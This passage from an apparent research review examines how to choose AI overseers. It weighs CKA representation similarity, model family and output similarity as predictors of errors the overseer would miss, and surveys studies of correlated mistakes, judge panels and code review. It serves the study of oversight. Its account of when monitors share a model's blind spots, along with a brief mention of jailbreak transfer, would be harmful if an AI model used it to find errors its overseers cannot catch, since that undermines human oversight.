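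If the hypothesis is right, the strongest candidate overseers will all have similar representations, whatever their family. That might not matter much if they were converging on the truth, and Huh and colleagues expect models to make fewer false statements as they grow. But their mathematical argument covers an idealized world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain networks learn to represent two events a and b so that the dot product of their activations equals, up to a constant:

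log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

This measures how much more often the two events occur together than they would by chance. Text is not a fully faithful record of events, because people also write down popular misconceptions. Models that converge on the statistics of text could therefore converge on its errors too.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first appeared. Agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. When Gröger and colleagues applied their correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They call the remaining convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

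You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the convergence extends beyond near neighbors. For each model, they connected all the inputs using links with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two models shared. This overall structure also became more similar as models improved, but exact distances agreed much less. CKA depends on such numerical relations, so it could give two models a low score even if they group the same inputs together. Both re-examinations compared models of different kinds, such as vision and language models, so they don't show how fast language models are converging with one another.

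### The same outputs from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two networks can have the same outputs with different representations, or similar representations with different outputs. They studied a network with two layers. The first layer turns an input x into activations h = W₁x, and the second turns these into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q:

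(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The activations change from h to Qh, but the second layer undoes the change, so the output stays the same.

In the simplest case, Q multiplies one activation by 10 and the second layer divides its weight on that activation by 10. Suppose the layer has 100 uncorrelated activations that all vary equally. CKA between the original and altered layers is 0.20, yet the two networks give the same output for every input. If one network oversaw the other, it would make all the same mistakes, even though the low CKA would suggest it was a good choice.

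In the opposite case, two networks have the same first layer, but every weight in the second layer of one has the reverse sign in the other. CKA between their activations is 1, but if a positive output means "true" and a negative one means "false", the networks disagree about every claim.

The rescaling trick also works in networks with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, as long as the multiplier is positive. Braun and colleagues took one such network, trained to recognize handwritten digits, and changed its activations for 1,024 images until, plotted together, they looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

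Trained networks may not use all this freedom. Braun and colleagues show that a network can be as robust as possible to small random changes in its weights only if its representations reflect its task. Large activations amplify errors in the weights they are multiplied by, so making one activation ten times larger usually makes the network more fragile. Training methods that favor small weights could therefore push networks towards similar representations. Good performance on new data does not push them this way, so two accurate models can still have different representations. The proof shows that this is possible, but only measurements on real language models can show how often it happens.

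### Similarity on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang measured CKA separately on problems that language models got right and problems they got wrong. They gave 16 models from eight families 800 problems, 200 each on grade-school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before the model began to answer. The main results come from 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which form 91 pairs. They used the other two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to check whether the results hold for larger models.

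Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hardest problems, which at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 easiest, which at least ten solved. SVCCA and mutual nearest neighbors were also higher on the hard problems, and adding the two large models gave almost the same gap, 0.901 against 0.839. If models became similar by learning the truth, we would expect the opposite pattern, with the most similarity on problems they can solve.

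Usama and Chang also sorted the problems by how each pair of models had answered them.

| Problems on which the two models were | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.897 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.935 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| Giving the same answer | 0.906 |
| Giving different answers | 0.951 |

The first three rows seem to support choosing a dissimilar overseer, since similarity is highest when both models fail. The last two do not, because CKA is higher when the models disagree, as it was in 83 of the 91 pairs. Two models can both be wrong and still give different answers, and an overseer that compared its own answer with the overseen model's would then object. High CKA therefore did not mean the models were making the same mistake.

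Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which would limit how much the models can differ. In six models, attention was more evenly spread on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in absolute value. Usama and Chang did not test whether changing the attention changes the similarity.

The pattern also depends on the subject. It was clear in science and common misconceptions, where CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 and 0.084, but the gap was only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang explain the reversal by arguing that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. They proposed this after seeing the result, and it would need testing on other subjects with few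 correct methods, such as formal logic.

### From reading the problem to answering it

The models' representations were much more similar in early layers than in late ones. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. This suggests that models process a problem similarly at first but compute their answers differently, which would explain how models with similar representations can still give different answers.

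The size of the drop is uncertain because the same paper gives an average of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison. It also reports an overall average of 0.612 for trained models, well below the averages for both easy and hard problems. These figures may cover different layers, but the paper does not explain why they differ.

Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, so some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that high similarity on ordinary sentences can't show whether models agree about what the sentences mean or are responding to the words those sentences share. This matters for an overseer because "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" have nearly the same words.

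Two models may both represent information that has little effect on their answers. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The classifier was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the classifier's directions from a model's own activations, only 3% to 7% of that model's answers changed. A high CKA could therefore reflect information that both models have but hardly use.

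### What this means for choosing by CKA

An overseer needs to be right when the overseen model is wrong, so the relevant rows in the table are "both wrong" and "one right, one wrong". Their averages differ by only 0.024. Some of that difference may be an artifact, because ordinary CKA tends to be higher with fewer inputs and the number of problems in each row varied from pair to pair.

A bigger obstacle to using these results is that Usama and Chang compared different problems using the same models, whereas a developer choosing an overseer compares different models on the same problems. Suppose candidate A has a CKA with the overseen model of 0.95 on hard problems and 0.90 on easy ones, and candidate B has 0.85 and 0.80. Both are more similar to the overseen model on hard problems, as in the study, but a developer can't tell from this which candidate shares more of the overseen model's mistakes.

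Usama and Chang advise against choosing models for an ensemble by low CKA and recommend choosing models whose outputs differ. They infer this from the gap between early and late layers and did not test it by building ensembles. Their results give good reason not to treat low CKA as a sign that two models will make different mistakes. The results don't rule out that choosing by low CKA helps a little, especially if researchers measure CKA in the late layers, where models differ most.

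### Evidence that similarity can predict failure

Some results link similar representations to shared errors. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that inputs that defeat one model's safety training work more often on models with similar representations. In the ReSi benchmark, CKA also tracked differences in individual predictions moderately well, but that test compared models that differed only in their random starting points.

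*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that CKA between two vision models correlates highly with how often they pick the same odd one out from a set of images. But the models' choices in this test come directly from how close together they represent the images, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. An overseer's verdict depends on many further steps. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, found little research on how representations relate to outputs. In one of the studies it covers, Procrustes alignment usually tracked changes in behavior better than CKA did.

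Another way to test the link is to deliberately make models less similar. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles whose members had low CKA with one another. In image classification, a simple classifier did substantially better on new kinds of data when it used features from these ensembles rather than from ensembles of independently trained networks. In language modeling, none of the many versions Yunis tried beat the ordinary ensembles. Low CKA can thus bring useful diversity in image classification, but there is no sign yet that it does in language modeling.

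Comparing what models write has worked better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers shared, since similar texts take up less space when compressed together, and corrected for the answers' length and the characters in them. On ten separate benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer less often, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy and the meaning of their answers.

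The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose groups of five models that decided by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The study tested voting groups rather than overseers, but it comes close to what is missing for CKA because it measured similarity on one set of texts and errors on another.

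### The missing experiment

No study appears to have used CKA or SVCCA to choose overseers and then measured how well they oversee. Goel and colleagues studied overseers but calculated similarity from the models' answers rather than their representations. Potter and colleagues used CKA but compared it with how models behave towards one another rather than with the errors those models catch.

As a first step, Usama and Chang could check whether pairs of models with higher CKA share more errors than the models' accuracy alone would predict. They already have the necessary activations and answers for 91 pairs.

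A full experiment could use 12 overseen models and 20 candidate overseers, with several from each family. All would have to be open models so that researchers could read their activations. The researchers would measure similarity on one set of texts using bias-corrected CKA. The overseers would then judge the overseen models' answers to other questions of the same kind. Researchers would set each overseer's cutoff so that it rejected 5% of correct answers, because otherwise an overseer could miss fewer errors just by rejecting more answers.

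The analysis has to separate the effect of similarity from the overseer's general ability. One way is to fit this equation to the results:

mᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + c·sᵢⱼ + d·fᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is the share of model i's errors that overseer j misses, sᵢⱼ is their similarity, and fᵢⱼ is 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The term aᵢ accounts for some models' errors being harder to detect, bⱼ accounts for some overseers being worse in general, and eᵢⱼ is the residual. If c were 0.2, an overseer with a similarity of 0.5 would catch six more of every 100 errors than an equally able one with a similarity of 0.8. If c were near zero, CKA would not help predict missed errors once we knew whether the two models shared a family.

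The 240 pairs would not be independent, because each model appears in many of them. Tieman and Markou accounted for this by resampling whole models rather than pairs when estimating uncertainty. The researchers should also decide in advance which layers to compare, since the best of many choices could look good by chance.

Researchers could then test CKA for selecting overseers, using overseen models that were not part of the analysis. For each overseen model, they would take a group of about equally accurate candidates and pick the one with the lowest CKA to that model. They would compare the overseen model's errors that this candidate missed with those missed by a random pick from the group, by a pick from another family, and by the candidate whose answers differed most from the overseen model's. Picking by family or by answers doesn't require access to activations, so CKA would be worth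 measuring only if it did better than both.

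## How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have compared hundreds of language models, including closed ones, and counted the mistakes that pairs of models share. Some count every question that both models get wrong, and others count only those on which both give the same wrong answer.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models match on most questions simply because both are usually right. If each gets 90% right, independently of the other, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, which corrects for this when comparing image classifiers with people:

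k = (c − e) / (1 − e), where e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and e is the value of c expected from independent models. A score of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions.

Goel and colleagues criticize error consistency for treating two different wrong answers as a match and for ignoring confidence. For example, if one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives 51% and 49%, their top answers differ even though their predictions are nearly identical.

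Their own measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for k but redefines c and e. Suppose each model picked its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. The chance that both pick the same option is the product of their two probabilities for each option, added up over the options, and c is the average of this over all questions. For questions with n options, the expected agreement is:

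e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option. The first term is the chance that both pick the correct option. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one, assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting.

Suppose two models answer four-option questions and each gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

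The table compares the two measures for pairs of models that are always certain of their answers and each get 70% of four-option questions right. The last column is the share of one model's errors that the other repeats with the same wrong answer. An overseer that approved only answers matching its own would miss these errors.

| How the two models fail | Error consistency | CAPA | Errors repeated |
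|---|---|---|---|
| On entirely different questions | −0.43 | −0.25 | 0% |
| Independently, picking wrong options at random | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Together on 14% of questions, with the same answer on 10% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 33% |
| On the same questions, always with different answers | 1 | 0.38 | 0% |
| On the same questions, picking wrong options at random | 1 | 0.58 | 33% |
| On the same questions, with the same answers | 1 | 1 | 100% |

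Error consistency gives the last three pairs the same score, while CAPA gives them different scores. But CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, so it doesn't measure the rate of missed errors. The models in the pair with a CAPA of 0.38 repeat none of each other's errors, while those in the pair with a CAPA of 0.25 repeat a third of them. A buyer who has an answer key can calculate the last column directly.

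### A survey of 130 models

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, using questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

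The trend does not seem to be caused by strong models failing only on hard questions, where mistakes might overlap more. CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty and rose slightly on the hardest questions. The trend also held in every MMLU-Pro subject and in most of the reasoning tasks, some of which had too few questions for a reliable result. It also appeared when similarity was measured by error consistency, but not when it was measured by the distance between the models' full probability distributions.

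The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow users' requests) than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data.

They also looked at architecture by comparing two Falcon3 models with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral. One Falcon3 model is a transformer, like most language models, and the other uses a different design called Mamba.

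| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and outside transformers | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and outside transformers | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes different. Their figures could also mean that a new architecture helps, since the instruction-tuned Mamba model had less than half as much in common with the outside models as its transformer counterpart did. Both interpretations are tentative because the comparison covers only one Mamba family and two outside developers.

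### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The paper covers 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard that includes many closed models.

When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on that leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Because Goel and colleagues used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, Helm is the more independent check on their result.

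The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it isn't the share of errors an overseer would miss. If an overseer is wrong on half of the questions that the overseen model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it repeats 30% of the overseen model's errors.

A regression estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement when the others stay the same. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations, so the last row compares two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average with two models of average accuracy.

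| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Switching to a stronger overseer from another company could therefore increase agreement on wrong answers.

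Some models from different companies also made very similar mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, and Meta had built one of them from the other's language model.

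The same study had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. People can reasonably disagree about such ratings, so not every gap is a mistake.

### How many independent votes a panel has

A developer could use a panel of overseers instead of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such a panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

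The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. Let each judge's error be 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, with variance v, and let every pair of judges have error correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With k judges there are k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

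v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The average correlation among the nine judges was 0.391, so together they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, two judges are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes and five to 1.95. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

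All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, their individual error rates would imply about 29 items that all nine got right and almost certainly none that all nine got wrong. On 29 of the 51 items, the judges all gave the same wrong answer, so a reviewer who looked only at disagreements would never have seen those items.

Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

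Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators would be worth four to six independent votes on these tasks. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the answer key is a majority vote of human annotators. The formula describes averaging, so it is less informative about a single overseer. With an average error rate of 32% and a correlation of 0.391, one judge is wrong on about 59% of the items that another gets wrong.

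### Questions that every model gets wrong

A developer can't work out from pairwise correlations how often all the available overseers fail at once. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example of three models that are each wrong half the time. The table illustrates the example with two ways their errors could fall across four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong, first case | Models that are wrong, second case |
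|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one. The pairwise correlations are therefore all zero, as they would be if the models were independent. But in the first case the three models are never all wrong on the same question, while in the second they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

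Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a competition mathematics dataset. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3% of the problems, and a simpler version that used only the average correlation predicted 2.1%.

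A small set of questions that defeats every model could explain the gap. Suppose all models fail on a share π of the questions and each fails independently on a share α of the rest. Then m models all fail on this share of the questions:

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

If π is 5% and α is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten models on 5.0%. Adding more models cannot bring the share below 5%. Consistent with this, the standard model's predictions were accurate for pairs and became less accurate as Chen added models.

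Joint failure also depended on the kind of task.

| Task | Number of models | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| The same science questions without the options | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

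When 52 models answer a question with four options, at least one usually guesses right. Removing the options prevents these lucky guesses, but that test also used fewer models, which makes joint failure more likely. AI judges graded the open answers, and the count ranged from 3 to 19 depending on how many judges had to accept an answer. Multiple-choice leaderboards, including the two that supplied most of the evidence on pairs of models, may therefore understate how often models fail together in open-ended work.

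These counts suggest that a well-chosen overseer could catch some errors. The best single model on MATH-500 was wrong on about 54 of the 330 problems, and on about 37 of those, at least one other model was right. Chen's joint failures also include cases where the models gave different wrong answers, which would show up as disagreement. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 science problems.

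### Newer models and other tasks

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which reason before giving a verdict, with decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer. These two kinds of judge might be expected to make different mistakes. The paper tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judges scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria, and their verdicts were compared with human ones.

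When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers also repeated these errors.

The two kinds of judge may be less different than they look, at least in the Decider's case, because Perplexity built it by fine-tuning a Qwen language model. The human verdicts are also open to question. On criteria with several levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters, and most gave lower scores than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. If so, some of the shared errors would be differences in standards.

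*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

Forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Forecasters can share errors without sharing a flaw, because if three of them reasonably give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are off by 80 percentage points in the same direction. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that bad luck explains only part of the models' overlap, though those figures come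 from other questions.

No one appears to have repeated the survey of 130 models with models from late 2026, so it is unclear whether models' mistakes are still becoming more alike. The newer studies show that the overlap is still substantial.

### Why models share mistakes

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes different models' errors correlate. Suppose two models each fail on 50% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they fail together on 13% of all questions, instead of the 9% expected from their average error rate of 30%. The correlation between their errors is 0.19.

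Kohli tried to remove this effect by simulating judges that erred independently at each level of difficulty. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% when he used finer levels. But he measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and a question that is easy for people can be hard for models. Goel and colleagues instead ranked questions by how many models failed on them, so a question would count as hard merely because every model had learned the same false answer from the same website.

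Faulty answer keys can also make models appear to share more errors than they do. Consider two models whose real errors are independent, on a test of 1,000 four-option questions with 30 wrong answers in the key. If each model really fails on 30% of questions, they will give the same answer on about 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each really fails on 3%, the figure rises to about 94%, because on most of those questions both models are right and the key is wrong. Models could therefore seem to share more mistakes as they improve, even if their real errors remain independent.

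Faulty labels probably aren't the main reason for the trend Goel and colleagues found. Llama-3.1-70B, one of their stronger models, scored only 51% on MMLU-Pro, far too low for faulty labels to account for most of its errors. They matter more on tests that models have nearly mastered. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 questions in a 1,500-question image test on which every usable model answer was the same and contradicted the key. That is 8.9% of the test, close to earlier estimates of its labeling error rate. In *LLMs as a Jury*, two of the six unanimous errors in science were correct answers that the grader rejected because of their format.

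The format of a test can have a similar effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small Llama model. Rotating the options revealed this preference, because the errors followed the letter instead of the question.

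Shared training data is a more worrying cause, because the errors it produces are real. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which base models can reproduce. Later training removes some of these, including common misconceptions. But if developers also use similar data for that training, it could give their models new shared errors, which would fit the steeper trend among instruction-tuned models.

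Finally, one model may have learned from another through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested when this passes on errors, using teachers that sometimes cut lists off after the seventh item. One teacher did this in 2.25% of its answers. Its student made the same error in about 1.5% of answers when the training objective penalized it for giving too little probability to what the teacher might write. With the reverse objective, which penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would be unlikely to write, the error appeared in none of 6,400 answers. Models with the same teacher therefore don't necessarily make the same errors.

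### How to tell the causes apart

To separate the mistakes a particular pair of models shares from those all models share, Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models in their study to estimate, for each question, how often two wrong models pick the same answer. They count only the pair's agreement beyond that baseline. This accounts for wrong options that many models pick, and it should also remove much of the effect of faulty labels. But it would hide an error that every model had learned from the same public text, because that error would be part of the baseline.

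The cause matters because it determines what a developer should do.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Would an outside overseer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty labels | The overlap disappears after experts correct the answer key | No, because these are not real errors |
| Shared difficulty | The overlap remains between models with no common data or teacher | Only if it is better at the task |
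| Shared data | The overlap is smaller between models trained on different texts | Yes, if its training data really differ |
| Distillation | The overlap grows after one model learns from the other | Yes, if it didn't learn from the same teacher |

Researchers could test these causes together by training small student models from scratch. They would prepare two collections of text, each with different false facts planted in it, and two teacher models with different false beliefs. Pairs of students would share both a collection and a teacher, only one of these, or neither. Researchers could then use the planted errors to measure how much each source passes on. A separate set of questions with expert-checked answers would show how many mistakes students have in common even when they share neither source. Small models may not behave like the largest ones, but commercial developers rarely disclose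 enough about their training data and teachers for anyone to run this comparison on their models.

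## What an overseer from another family adds

Developers can test whether an overseer from another family catches more of a model's mistakes than one from the same family, even though they can rarely find out why two models share mistakes. In most published comparisons, however, the overseers differ in ability as well as family.

### Judging fixed claims

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Their 15 open models had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and GPT-J families. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive. Two models had no data for the film reviews, which left 498 pair-dataset combinations.

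The family comparison used probes on the models' last-layer activations rather than the models' yes-or-no answers. One type, the mass-mean probe, separately averages the activations for known true claims and known false ones, then classifies a new claim by which side of the midpoint its activations fall on. The other uses logistic regression to find the weighting of activations that best separates true claims from false ones.

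| Pairs compared | Probe | Error correlation, same family | Other family | False agreement, same family | Other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five families | Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| All five families | Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Three largest families | Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.30 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Three largest families | Logistic | 0.42 | 0.38 | 8.4% | 8.4% |

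Changing families made errors less correlated in every row, but it lowered false agreement for only one type of probe. The last two rows leave out OLMo and GPT-J, which had one model each and so could appear only in cross-family pairs. Those two models were also less accurate than average, so including them made other families look worse as overseers.

The drop in correlation had little effect on false agreement because it changes only one of the two terms in the formula. With mass-mean probes in the three largest families, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the part expected from independent errors rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. When the researchers kept only pairs whose models differed in size by a factor of less than 1.5, neither the drop in correlation nor the drop in false agreement was statistically significant, but the 72 remaining combinations were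 too few to show that there was no difference.

These percentages are shares of all false claims, which makes the gain look smaller than it is for oversight. The mass-mean probes accepted about 21% of false claims, so an overseer would miss roughly 46 of every 100 errors if it came from the same family and 43 if it came from another. For two models with the same error rate p, dividing the formula by p gives the share of errors missed:

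p + r(1 − p)

Lowering r by 0.07, as in the third row of the table, can therefore prevent at most seven misses per 100 errors, and it prevents that many only when both models make very few mistakes.

Which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. False agreement ranged from about 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. The best cross-family pair matched or beat the best same-family pair on four of the five datasets, but there were 82 cross-family pairs to choose from and only 23 same-family pairs. When the researchers shuffled the family labels, most of this advantage remained.

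It is unclear how far these results apply to an overseer that answers in text. The probes' mistakes were no more independent than the mistakes in the models' own answers, with an average correlation of 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for answers. The researchers also switched off reasoning in the six models that could reason before answering. The models judged fixed claims rather than one another's work.

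### Checking another model's solutions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check one another's solutions. They tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each verifier saw a problem and a solution, reasoned about them, and marked the solution correct or incorrect.

One study measured a verifier's value by assuming that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. The verifier gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier. Gains were largest when the verifier and solver came from different families, smaller when they were different models from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions.

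Part of this pattern could come from the measure. The table shows gains for a hypothetical verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions.

| Solver's accuracy | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy of accepted solutions | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 82% | 22 points |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 9 points |
| 90% | 30% | 96% | 6 points |

The verifiers in the first and third rows are equally discerning, but the gain is much smaller in the third because the solver has less room to improve. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, while its average over other families includes weaker solvers.

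The rate at which verifiers accepted wrong solutions is therefore better evidence. More accurate models accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the solutions that 12 of the models wrote. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, including among pairs from different families. But a strong solver's remaining mistakes may simply be harder to detect, including for other strong models that write similar solutions.

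Some models had already gained what they could from checking their own work. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models showed signs of rechecking in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a mistake survives such a check, the same model probably can't easily find it on a second look.

The results may understate the value of an unrelated verifier. No model in the study had more than 72 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek-R1 models within that limit are built on Qwen and Llama models. Some pairs counted as cross-family are therefore closely related.

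### Claude and GPT as code reviewers

GitHub's figures for Rubber Duck don't include results for Claude reviewing its own code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares self-review with review by another model on 116 medium and hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution, then reviewed both their own draft and the other model's. The reviewer could not run the code, and it returned either the original draft or a corrected version as the final program.

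| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| GPT | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT | GPT | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer for both writers. It beat GPT by 8.6 points on Claude's drafts and by 5.2 points on GPT's, or 6.9 points on average. The formula for the benefit of closeness cancels out differences in the reviewers' general ability by taking half the difference between those two leads, which gives a 1.7-point advantage to reviewers from the writer's own family. That is only two problems out of 116 and could easily be chance, but the experiment shows no sign that a reviewer helps because it is different.

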